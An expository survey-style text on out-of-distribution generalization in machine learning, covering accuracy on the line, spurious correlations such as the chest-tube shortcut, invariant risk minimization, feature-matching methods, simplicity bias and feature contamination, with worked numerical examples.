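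They rescaled both axes with the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so that a small improvement near 100% counts for as much as a large one near 50%. On these axes, the points often fell close to a straight line:

$$\mathrm{probit}(\mathrm{acc}_{OOD}) \approx a \cdot \mathrm{probit}(\mathrm{acc}_{ID}) + b$$

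The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, which is 1 if every point lies exactly on the line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, $R^2$ was 0.995 and 0.997 on two newer test sets built by imitating the original collection process. For 162 models on the satellite images from WILDS, it was 0.984. On wildlife photographs from new camera traps, it was 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet but only 0.536 for models trained from scratch, and the two groups followed different lines.

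The fit is remarkable because the models differed so much. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, stopping its training early or training it on only a fraction of the data moved it along the line but not away from it.

These results suggest that making models better on their own distribution will also make them better elsewhere. Many researchers also took the rising line as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. If models improved their in-distribution accuracy mainly by exploiting correlations that fail in new domains, the better models should do worse in those domains and the line should slope down. Miller and colleagues concluded more narrowly that better in-distribution performance "reliably improves" performance elsewhere, but that it was unclear whether this was the best way to improve it.

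Out-of-distribution accuracy can rise with in-distribution accuracy and still be much lower. The lines in the study did not follow the diagonal, on which the two accuracies would be equal. If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, for example, a model with 84.1% accuracy in distribution has 50% out of distribution, and one with 97.7% has 84.1%. A developer who wants 97.7% in the new domain needs about 99.9% in the old one, or roughly one error in 740 cases. The developer also has to know $a$ and $b$, which normally requires labelled data from the new domain. In-distribution accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether a model is safe to use there.

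The line is also of little use for predicting differences between models with nearly equal in-distribution accuracy. Miller and colleagues' models ranged from poor to excellent, while the 50 copies of ResNet-50 all had almost the same held-out accuracy, so the two studies are compatible. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 versions of a larger network that had first learned from a much bigger collection of images. Its mean accuracy was higher than ResNet-50's on both ImageNet (86.2% against 75.9%) and ObjectNet (52.0% against 25.9%). But the standard deviation among the 30 versions was 1.9 points on photographs with reduced contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones. Held-out accuracy can therefore show that one kind of network is better than another, even when it is of little use for choosing between copies of the same network.

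### Where the line breaks

Camelyon17 was the clearest exception Miller and colleagues found. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation at the new hospital, and starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet did not tighten the relation. Training on strongly altered copies of the images reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. One possible explanation is that images from the same slide or hospital resemble one another, so a model that misreads one tends to misread thousands. The relation was also weak for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, such as random pixel noise, and for a version of the wildlife data that split the training and test photographs differently.

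Models with higher held-out accuracy can even do worse out of distribution. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* reports this for several datasets and argues that earlier studies missed it because they examined a biased selection of models. One example is Camelyon17, with models from different seeds and stages of training. The pattern was especially clear when the training procedure pushed models towards different solutions of the same task. In such a case, a developer who keeps choosing the model with the best held-out accuracy will at some point reduce accuracy in the new domain.

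In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy data together with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label, can cause models with higher in-distribution accuracy to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. A flexible model can fit a wrongly labelled training example by giving weight to nuisance features. This may do little harm in distribution, but it can cause many errors in a domain where those features take other values. For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error that depends on the noise and the nuisance features.

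### When a shift can reveal a spurious correlation

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy results from researchers' choice of datasets. A test in a new domain can expose a model's reliance on a spurious correlation only if that correlation changes enough there. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for this. Earlier work from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition. The correlations between the label and non-causal features must either reverse in the new domain or have a sufficiently lower signal-to-noise ratio there.

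Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a case that shows why a small change is not enough. Researchers trained a model to recognize collapsed lungs on X-rays, but many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. The model learned to look for the tube. A model like this is useless for the patients who need it most, those not yet diagnosed.

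Suppose that half of the patients have a collapsed lung. Signs in the lung point to the right answer in 80% of cases, and the tube does so in 90% of cases at the training hospital. Suppose also that the two are independent among patients with the same diagnosis. When they disagree, the tube is more likely to be right, so the best rule for the training hospital always follows the tube. That rule is 90% accurate there, while a rule that uses only the lung is 80% accurate.

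Suppose the tube indicates the right answer in a fraction $q$ of cases at a new hospital, while the signs in the lung stay as reliable as before. The tube rule has an accuracy of $q$ and the lung rule still has 80%. If $q$ is 85%, the correlation has weakened, but the tube rule is still more accurate at both hospitals. A benchmark with this shift shows accuracy on the line and ranks the wrong model first. The order changes only if $q$ is below 80%. Patients who have not been treated yet have no tube, so the tube rule classifies them all as healthy. It is right about half of them and misses every collapsed lung.

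Salaudeen and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold. They also audit the leading datasets, including those in WILDS and in DomainBed, a widely used suite of image datasets. Most still show accuracy on the line, so Salaudeen and colleagues call them misspecified as tests of robustness to spurious correlations. This would also explain why ordinary ERM often has the highest out-of-distribution accuracy on such datasets, since the correlations it uses still help there.

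Only a few datasets meet the condition. Colored MNIST does so by construction, because its test domain reverses the link between colour and digit. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) describes Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds (where the background is the misleading feature) as datasets with a simple spurious signal that changes strongly, in contrast to the subtler shifts typical of DomainBed. Salaudeen and colleagues also found that spurious correlations are a concern in CivilComments, a WILDS dataset for recognizing toxic online comments. For new benchmarks, they suggest looking for real-world events that change correlations, such as a pandemic.

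Stanford HAI reports their advice to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line. That is a sensible first filter, but it can't be the only one. A shift that meets the conditions breaks the line, but so can other factors, including the noisy labels that Sanyal and colleagues studied. A benchmark on which spurious correlations persist may also still be a fair test for a developer whose new domain resembles the benchmark's.

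*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in question answering. It tested whether the usual out-of-distribution datasets reveal shortcuts already documented in existing models. Some of these datasets did so much less well than a simple in-distribution test, partly because the same shortcuts worked in both the training data and the out-of-distribution data.

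### Subsets in which better models do worse

A benchmark that shows accuracy on the line as a whole may still contain many examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a method for finding such examples, OODSelect, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They train hundreds or thousands of models on the same training domains, and record each model's in-distribution accuracy and which examples from the test domain it gets right. They then search for a subset of $S$ test examples on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with in-distribution accuracy.

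There are far too many subsets to try them all. OODSelect therefore gives each of the $d$ test examples a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimize

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{ID},\, \mathrm{acc}^{s}_{OOD}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_{j=1}^{d} s_j\Big)^2$$

Here $s_j$ is the weight of example $j$, and $\mathrm{acc}^{s}_{OOD}$ is each model's accuracy on the weighted examples, after the same probit rescaling that Miller and colleagues used. The second term keeps the total weight close to $S$, and $\lambda$ controls how strictly. The models and their in-distribution accuracies stay the same, and only the choice of test examples changes.

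For each test domain, the table shows the largest subset in which the correlation is still −0.3 or lower. The last column uses the models' ranks instead of their accuracies, which makes it less sensitive to a few unusual models.

| Test domain | Correlation, all examples | Largest subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
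| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (photographs from a new collection) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camera traps, new location | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches, after other styles) | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

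Only the chest X-rays have such a subset with more than half of the examples, though CivilComments comes close. Smaller subsets can have much stronger negative correlations. Among 30,000 of the 71,433 X-rays, the correlation is −0.99, so higher in-distribution accuracy almost perfectly predicts lower accuracy on them.

Camelyon17 now seems to show accuracy on the line across all examples, although Miller and colleagues gave it as an exception. The choice of models may explain the discrepancy. Salaudeen and colleagues used 944 models, and mixing very weak models with very strong ones can produce a high correlation even if the strong ones differ widely from one another. The rank correlation for hospital 5 is only 0.48.

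A search through tens of thousands of examples can find some on which better models do worse by chance, but that pattern should disappear with new models. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used 60% of their models to select the examples, another 20% to choose the search settings, and the remaining 20% to compute the final correlations. Because the final models could be near-copies of the others, the researchers also ran a version in which whole families of architectures appeared only in the selection or only in the final test. The correlations became weaker, but the conclusions stayed the same.

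Random subsets did not show the effect. For 55,000 X-rays chosen at random, the correlation was 0.84, about the same as for the full set. Searches for subsets of different sizes selected many of the same examples. The search did not always find a large subset; in PACS, it found only 250 of the 3,929 sketches.

These checks make chance an unlikely explanation for most of the datasets, but they are less convincing for hospital 5 and the sketches. Salaudeen and colleagues write that outliers do not drive the results, since rank correlations lead to the same conclusions. For these two datasets, however, the rank correlation in the largest subset is positive, so a few unusual models may be responsible for the negative correlations there.

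Mistakes in the labels are harder to rule out. A good model will often give the true answer for a mislabelled image, which then counts as an error, so better models, including new ones, would do worse on such images without relying on anything spurious. Salaudeen and colleagues compared their subsets with the examples that models get wrong most often, and found correlations mostly near zero. But if almost every model gets an example wrong, the results vary too little to correlate with anything, so this comparison does not rule out label mistakes. Running the same search on fresh examples from the training domains would show how much of the effect appears without any shift.

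The examples in some of the subsets have recognizable features in common. In the camera-trap data, OODSelect tended to leave out bobcats in the middle of a daylight picture, which look like the training images, and to select bobcats partly hidden or photographed in infrared. Among the X-rays, the share with a finding in the category "Pleural Other" (the pleura is the lining around the lungs) rose from 61% in the full set to 68% in the subset, while the share without any finding hardly changed. MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that models that were better at diagnosis overall were worse for patients with pleural conditions or an enlargement of the heart or central chest. For the tissue images, nobody has yet explained what the selected examples have in common.

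In one version of the study's abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation "is often an artifact" of combining different kinds of examples. In the conference proceedings, they write that it "can be an artifact", which fits the evidence better because the size of the subsets varies so much between datasets. There is also disagreement about what should count as spurious. One view is that a correlation that helps on average in the new domain is not spurious, and a hospital that only wants the fewest errors overall should indeed pick the model with the best average. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the average can hide harm to particular groups. A hospital that treats many patients with pleural disease would need to test the models on those patients separately.

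## Correlations that hold across domains and correlations that do not

A correlation between a feature and the label is invariant if the expected label, given the feature, is the same in every domain under consideration. A spurious correlation helps prediction in the training domains but changes in others. Spurious correlations need not be accidental. For example, lung damage causes coughing, but a doctor cannot rely on coughing as a sign of lung damage in a clinic that hands out cough medicine.

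### One final step for every domain

Arjovsky and colleagues apply this idea to whole representations. A representation $\Phi$ elicits an invariant predictor if a single final step $w$ is optimal in every domain at once:

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e$$

Under the squared loss or cross-entropy, this amounts to requiring

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

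for every two domains $e$ and $e'$ and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both.

To see why, write $m^e(h)$ for the average label in domain $e$ among cases with features $h$. Under the squared loss, the risk of any final step splits into two parts:

$$R^e(w \circ \Phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e - m^e(\Phi(X^e)))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(m^e(\Phi(X^e)) - w(\Phi(X^e)))^2\big]$$

The first part is the scatter of the labels around their average, which does not depend on $w$. The second part is zero exactly when $w$ returns $m^e(h)$ for the feature values that occur in the domain, so $m^e$ is the best final step there. If the averages in two domains agree wherever their features overlap, a single $w$ can match both averages and be optimal in both domains. If they disagree at some shared $h$, no $w$ can be optimal in both, because $w$ returns only one value for each $h$.

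The condition is not defined in terms of a causal graph, so in principle anyone with labelled data from several domains can check it. It also allows the size of the errors to differ between domains. For example, smoking may predict lung damage with the same slope in two clinics, but less accurately in the clinic where other influences on the lungs vary more.

A representation can satisfy this condition without generalizing, because the condition only compares feature values that occur in both domains. Suppose each hospital's scanner prints its own mark on every X-ray, and the representation keeps the mark. Then no feature value occurs at two hospitals, so the condition holds automatically, even if $w$ contains a separate rule for each hospital. Those rules may not work at a new hospital with a new mark.

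### Three regressions in two clinics

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the definition with the model of smoking ($X_1$), lung damage ($Y$) and coughing ($X_2$), now with a variance $s$ that differs between domains:

$$X_1 := \mathcal{N}(0, s), \qquad Y := X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, s), \qquad X_2 := Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

One training clinic has $s = 10$ and the other has $s = 20$. Smoking and the other influences on the lungs vary more from patient to patient in the second clinic.

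With a single input, the least-squares slope is the covariance of the input and the label divided by the variance of the input. For smoking, both are $s$, so the slope is 1 in every clinic. For coughing, the covariance is $2s$ and the variance is $2s + 1$, so the slope is $2s/(2s+1)$, which depends on the clinic.

With both inputs, there are two estimates of the lung damage. Smoking gives the estimate $X_1$, with an error variance of $s$, and coughing gives the estimate $X_2$, with an error variance of 1. The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its error variance:

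$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{s+1}X_1 + \frac{s}{s+1}X_2$$

| Inputs | Best rule, $s = 10$ | Best rule, $s = 20$ | Squared error, $s = 10$ | Squared error, $s = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | $X_1$ | $X_1$ | 10 | 20 |
| Coughing | $0.952\,X_2$ | $0.976\,X_2$ | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Both | $0.091\,X_1 + 0.909\,X_2$ | $0.048\,X_1 + 0.952\,X_2$ | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Only the regression on smoking has the same coefficient in both clinics. The other coefficients change between clinics, but the differences are so small that they hardly affect the training error. If the second clinic used the first clinic's rule for both inputs, its error would rise from 0.95 to 0.99.

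ERM on an equal mixture of the two clinics gives coughing a weight of 15/16, and any other mixture still gives it a weight between 10/11 and 20/21. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, minimizing the highest risk across the training domains is equivalent to ERM with different weights on the domains. That method therefore relies on coughing too.

Whether comparing clinics reveals that the cough is an unreliable predictor depends on how the clinics differ. Suppose the variance of smoking is 10 in one clinic and 20 in the other, but the other influences on the lungs have variance 10 in both. Then the best rule using both inputs gives them weights of 1/11 and 10/11 in both clinics, because the weights depend only on the error variances of the two estimates. The rule is therefore an invariant predictor across these two clinics, and nothing in their data indicates that it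 will fail where doctors hand out cough medicine.

### How much the cough has to change

Suppose a developer learns a rule from data in the clinic with $s = 10$ and then uses it in a new clinic, where smoking affects the lungs as before but something has changed the cough. The table compares the rule that uses both inputs with the rule that uses smoking alone.

| Cough in the new clinic | Squared error, both inputs | Squared error, smoking alone |
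|---|---|---|
| $Y$ + noise of variance 1 (no change) | 0.91 | 10 |
| $Y$ + noise of variance 5 | 4.2 | 10 |
| $Y$ + noise of variance 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Independent noise of variance 1 | 19.1 | 10 |
| $-Y$ + noise of variance 1 | 70.3 | 10 |

In the first three rows, the error of the rule with both inputs is $(N_Y - 10N_2)/11$, where $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are the noise in the lung damage and in the cough. If $N_2$ has variance $v$, the squared error is $(10 + 100v)/121$, which reaches 10 at $v = 12$. The variance of the noise in the cough can therefore grow twelvefold before the invariant rule does as well as the rule with both inputs. The cough is still informative at that point, and a rule refitted to that clinic would use it and have a squared error of about 5.5.

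In the fourth row, the cough is unrelated to lung damage. The error is then $\frac{10}{11}X_1 + N_Y - \frac{10}{11}N_2$, with variance 19.1, barely better than the variance of 20 from predicting the average damage for everyone. In the last row, the correlation is reversed, and the error is $\frac{20}{11}X_1 + \frac{21}{11}N_Y - \frac{10}{11}N_2$. Its variance is 70.3, about three and a half times the variance from predicting the average.

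Relying only on invariant correlations therefore protects a model when the other correlations change, but makes it less accurate when they hold. The loss of accuracy is large in this example because smoking is such a weak predictor. If an animal's shape identifies a cow almost perfectly, ignoring the pasture reduces accuracy very little.

### Three kinds of invariance

Methods for learning invariant representations disagree about what should stay the same. Some match the distribution of the features, $P(\Phi(X))$, across domains. Others match it separately for each label, $P(\Phi(X) \mid Y)$. Others, including invariant risk minimization, match the expected label given the features, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)]$. In the two training clinics, these requirements select different features:

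| What must match | Smoking | Coughing |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the feature | Fails: variance 10 against 20 | Fails: variance 21 against 41 |
| Distribution of the feature given the label | Fails: variance 5 against 10 | Holds: always $Y$ plus noise of variance 1 |
| Expected label given the feature | Holds: always $X_1$ | Fails: slope 0.952 against 0.976 |

A method that matches the features for each label would thus keep the cough and discard smoking, while a method that matches the expected label would do the opposite. (Matching the whole distribution of the label given the feature would exclude smoking as well, since the noise in the lung damage differs between the clinics.)

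Matching feature distributions across domains fails when label frequencies change. Suppose half of the cases are positive in the source domain and 90% are positive in the target. A classifier that is perfect in the source labels half of the cases there positive. If its features have the same distribution in the target, it also labels half of the target cases positive, so its accuracy there is between 40% and 60%. Arjovsky and colleagues use this example but mistakenly put the accuracy at no more than 20%. Their conclusion still holds, because a classifier without the matching could have transferred perfectly. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) describes a more general result, that when label frequencies differ, better feature alignment means a higher combined error in the two domains.

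Matching can fail even when the label frequencies are equal. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues give an example with a single number as input in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). In the source domain, inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 for inputs above −½. In the target domain, inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 for inputs below 1½. A rule that assigns label 1 only to inputs between −½ and 1½ is perfect in both domains.

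Suppose the representation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions match perfectly. But the label is 1 for source features in the upper half of that range and for target features in the lower half. Every classifier that uses these features is right in one domain exactly where it is wrong in the other, so one with zero error in the source has 100% error in the target.

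Matching the features for each label avoids both of these failures, but it assumes that members of a class look the same in every domain. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) points out that they often don't. For example, people in different places write the digit 7 differently, and patients' bodies differ between hospitals. The shape of the digit still determines the label, but its distribution within the class changes, so the method may discard it. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a related result for noisy binary labels and an input with finitely many values. If only the distribution of the inputs changes, almost no informative representation satisfies the matching condition, even though the unaltered input would be a good representation.

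Requiring the expected label given the features to be the same across domains is too strict when only the frequency of the label changes. In the earlier pneumonia example, a shadow on an X-ray meant a lower chance of the disease when fewer patients had it. A method that requires this chance to stay the same would discard the shadow as a feature, although the hospital could correct for the new frequency.

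Wang and Veitch (2022) argue in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* that the right requirement depends on the causal structure. One of their examples is a model that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand and worked better at some than at others. Lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops may have contributed to the differences. Wang and Veitch assume that such a nuisance factor affects the input but not the label, and that a hidden confounder links the factor to the label. For example, staff might leave the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight. They also assume that only the distribution of the confounder changes between domains.

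They prove that just three families of causal graphs fit these assumptions. In each, a different property of the unaffected part of the input stays constant:

- In the retina example, the disease causes the appearance of the eye. The distribution of the unaffected features given the disease is then the same in every clinic.
- A hospital may predict a disease from many medical tests, some of which measure its causes and others its effects, while patients' demographics confound them. Here the unaffected part consists of the causal parents, and the probability of the disease given those parents stays constant.
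- A website may predict whether readers will find a product review helpful, where cheerful people both write and judge reviews differently. The unaffected part of the text then has the same distribution for every type of product. (This is hard to believe of real reviews, since people write about different things in books and in headphones.)

Wang and Veitch also identify an approach that works for all three families. It alters each training image in every way that the nuisance factor could, for example by brightening and darkening it, and requires the representation to be the same for all versions. Nobody can list every possible alteration, however, and some alterations change the right answer, as when a recoloured photograph of a bird may appear to show a different species.

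### Why invariance alone is not enough

A representation that maps every input to the same constant passes the first two tests, and it passes the third whenever the average label is the same in all domains. In the two clinics, using this representation means predicting average lung damage for everyone, with errors of 20 and 40. The combination $X_2 - 2X_1$ is independent of lung damage in both clinics, so it is also invariant and equally useless. A method therefore needs a representation that is invariant and also predicts well.

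A representation may predict well and use features that are invariant across the training environments, yet still omit information needed elsewhere. Suppose every cow in the training photographs has horns. A network could recognize these cows perfectly by their horns and drop the rest of the animal's shape from its representation. The horns may be an invariant feature in every training country, but the network would fail on a hornless breed, and replacing its final step could not recover the missing shape.

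Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, turn this into a requirement that they consider necessary for generalization. The representation must keep all the information that the input contains about the invariant features:

$$I(g(X);\, g_c(X)) = I(X;\, g_c(X))$$

Here $g$ is the learned representation, $g_c$ is one that captures the invariant features, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Vuong and colleagues argue that feature-alignment methods can violate this requirement, since discarding information is an easy way to make domains look alike. They argue that combining several separately trained networks helps, because one network may capture a feature that another misses.

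A feature can also be stable across the training domains without having anything to do with the label's causes. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, mention shared equipment, similar backgrounds and image-processing artifacts as sources of stable but irrelevant features. Such a feature can do serious harm if it also predicts the label. For example, if every hospital in the training data inserts chest tubes at the same stage of treatment, the tube predicts a collapsed lung as consistently across those hospitals as the appearance of the lung does.

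Cheng and Li propose testing parts of a representation by intervening on them. They replace one part with the corresponding part from another image, and if the prediction becomes wrong, the part is necessary. To test whether the part is sufficient, they keep it and replace all the others. These tests can show that a classifier depends on a feature such as the chest tube, but they need domains in which the tube is misleading to show that this dependence is a mistake.

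The choice of what to hold constant can also prevent a network from generalizing to new domains. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studies a training objective that arranges the features of each class along its own direction in feature space. They trained a network this way on Waterbirds, where 95% of training images show water birds on water or land birds on land. The network correctly classified only 10.9% of water birds on a land background.

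Zhou and colleagues then required invariance, meaning that the same coding scheme must be optimal in every training domain. In their simple model, one feature always equals the label and another disagrees with it at a rate that varies by domain. They prove that a representation based entirely on the unstable feature can meet this requirement. That feature might disagree with the label in 1% of cases in one training domain, 2% in another and 98% in a new domain, where the classifier's error would also be 98%. The definition of Arjovsky and colleagues would exclude the feature because the expected label given the feature differs between the training domains. However, the label matches the feature with probability 99% in one and 98% in the other, and a small sample might not reveal that difference.

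### Why networks learn spurious correlations

In the clinics, ERM uses the cough because it contains information about the label that smoking does not. But networks also rely on spurious correlations when an invariant feature predicts the label perfectly. For example, they use the grass in the background to identify a cow, even though its shape is enough.

One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules before complicated ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues joined two pictures into one image. One class showed a handwritten 0 next to a car, and the other showed a 1 next to a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The networks used only the digit, so replacing the car with a truck did not change their predictions. Using larger networks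 or combining several did not fix this. The 2026 paper adds that the highest-ranked features inside such networks do detect the vehicle, so a network may learn more than its predictions show.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats this preference as a form of data compression, in which the best rule minimizes the combined length of its own description and a list of its exceptions. Suppose the shape rule takes 10,000 bits more to describe than the grass rule but has no exceptions, while the grass rule misclassifies 5% of the training images. Listing those exceptions takes about 0.29 bits per training image, so the grass rule gives the shorter total description up to about 35,000 images, and the shape rule does beyond that. If the grass rule has no exceptions in the training data, it gives the shorter description no matter how many images there are.

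The scale of a feature matters as well as its simplicity. In a dialogue that closes their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues describe a problem with $2n$ inputs and only $n$ examples, so that many different linear rules fit the data perfectly:

$$Y := 10^6 \cdot X_1\alpha_1, \qquad X_2 := 10^6 \cdot Y\alpha_2^\top \cdot e$$

The vectors $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ have length 1, and $e$ is 1 in one training domain and 10 in the other. Predicting $Y$ from its cause $X_1$ takes a weight vector of length one million. In the domain with $e = 1$, predicting it from its effect $X_2$ takes a weight vector of length one millionth. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the smallest weights that fit, so within that domain it relies almost entirely on the effect. In the other domain the correct weight on $X_2$ is a tenth as large, and a method that compares the domains could detect this mismatch.

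Scale and reliability can compensate for each other. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a linear model with two inputs: a core feature that always matches the label and has size $\beta_c$, and a spurious feature that matches it with probability $\alpha$ and has size $\beta_s$. The spurious feature dominates the early learning if

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

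The first step of gradient descent increases the two weights by these amounts, up to a common factor. A background that matches the animal in 95% of pictures dominates when it is more than about 1.1 times as large as the core feature. If it matches in only 60%, it has to be more than five times as large. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) extends this kind of result to a task that no linear rule can solve.

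Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked whether models can fail without any of these handicaps. In their tasks, a simple linear rule on the invariant features predicts the label perfectly, and the spurious feature is sometimes wrong. They found two reasons why training still uses the spurious feature.

Nagarajan and colleagues use the term geometric skew for one reason a classifier relies on background even when shape alone would separate cows from camels. On such data, gradient descent tends towards the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that put every training example at least a fixed distance on the right side of the boundary. They observed that these weights grow with the number of examples, perhaps because a larger dataset contains more unusual ones. Classifying every animal by shape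 alone therefore takes large weights. The weights can be smaller if the classifier uses the background for the many typical pictures and uses shape only as much as it needs to classify the few untypical ones correctly.

Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to classify only the untypical pictures by shape, divided by the size needed for all pictures. With a background feature of +1 or −1, its weight $w_{sp}$ satisfies

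$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{sp} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If $r = 0.04$, the weight is at least 0.6. Swapping the background then changes the classifier's score by at least 1.2. Training only guarantees a margin of 1, so the examples nearest the boundary are misclassified. If the background and the label are unrelated, $r$ is close to 1 and the weight must be close to zero because of its upper limit.

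The other reason, statistical skew, is about the speed of training. Even when the max-margin classifier ignores the background, the first steps of gradient descent give the background a weight, because it matches the label more often than not. Its share then shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. Halving the share requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

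To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made a dataset in which every image appears once with a matching spurious feature and once with a misleading one. They then copied the matching images until there were ten for every misleading one. The copies didn't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained with them relied more on the spurious feature.

Simplicity bias can also help. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, with Muon, a newer one that learns different features at more equal speeds. The training images were handwritten digits with a spurious pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because it learned mainly the digit. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned mainly the pixel, and Muon did better because it learned the digit at the same time.

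### Feature strength in language models

Text has dominant features too. If all the code in a training set is in Spanish and all the prose is in English, a language model fine-tuned to distinguish code from prose learns to distinguish Spanish from English instead. It then classifies English code as prose and Spanish prose as code.

Experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, set 37 features against each other in pairs. A single number for each feature, its strength, predicts most of the outcomes, much as chess ratings predict the results of games. When the strengths were estimated without the pair being predicted, the stronger feature won in 92% of cases. The language of the text was among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest, which is a problem for anyone training a classifier to detect them.

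A feature's strength also depends on the training method. The same experiments trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal representations as input. For probes, a feature's strength depended mostly on how far it shifted those representations on average, so scale largely determined the outcome, much as in the linear examples. The size of this shift was a weaker guide to a feature's strength in fine-tuning. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved a fine-tuned model towards it but hardly affected the probes. The exact ranking is tentative because other language models wrote and labelled the texts.

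### Failure without a spurious correlation

A feature can cause errors in a new domain even if it was uncorrelated with the label in training. Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to one colour channel of small photographs, regardless of the class, and made the line brighter in the test images, as a faulty camera might. The network's accuracy fell by at least 27 percentage points.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, propose a general mechanism for such failures. In their model, core features determine the label and background features are independent of it. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. During training, many neurons each come to respond to only one class.

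A neuron that outputs zero for an example learns nothing from it. The push that training gives to the neuron's weight on a background feature $z$ is therefore proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{1}_{\text{own class}} - \mathbf{1}_{\text{other class}}) \cdot \mathbf{1}_{\text{active}} \cdot z\big]$$

Suppose the two classes are equally common and the background feature averages 0.5 in both. If the neuron were active for every example, the two classes would push its weight on the background in opposite directions, and the total would be $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$. If it is active only for its own class, the total is 0.25. The neuron therefore learns the background along with the core features, although the background does not help predict the label.

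The neuron's positive weights on background features do no harm in training, where those features are always positive. In the new domain they are negative, which lowers the neuron's weighted sum and may switch it off, removing the contribution of the core features too. Zhang and colleagues prove that the network's risk approaches zero in the training domain but stays high in the new one. A purely linear network avoids the problem because the training updates to its background weights cancel out.

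The proof uses a drastic shift, in which every background feature leaves its training range. To see whether something similar happens in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the representations of CLIP and other pretrained models that do well out of distribution. The copies matched the originals in distribution, but they had only about half the originals' advantage over ordinary models on test sets related to ImageNet, and did even worse on wildlife photographs.

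Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain this gap, because any in the original's representation should affect both networks equally. This argument is flawed, because a copy learns to predict the original's features from training images and could use the background to do so wherever the two are correlated. More direct evidence comes from a test in which the researchers added red pixels, unrelated to the label, around the images in CIFAR-10. Visualizations showed that the network's deeper features encoded the colour.

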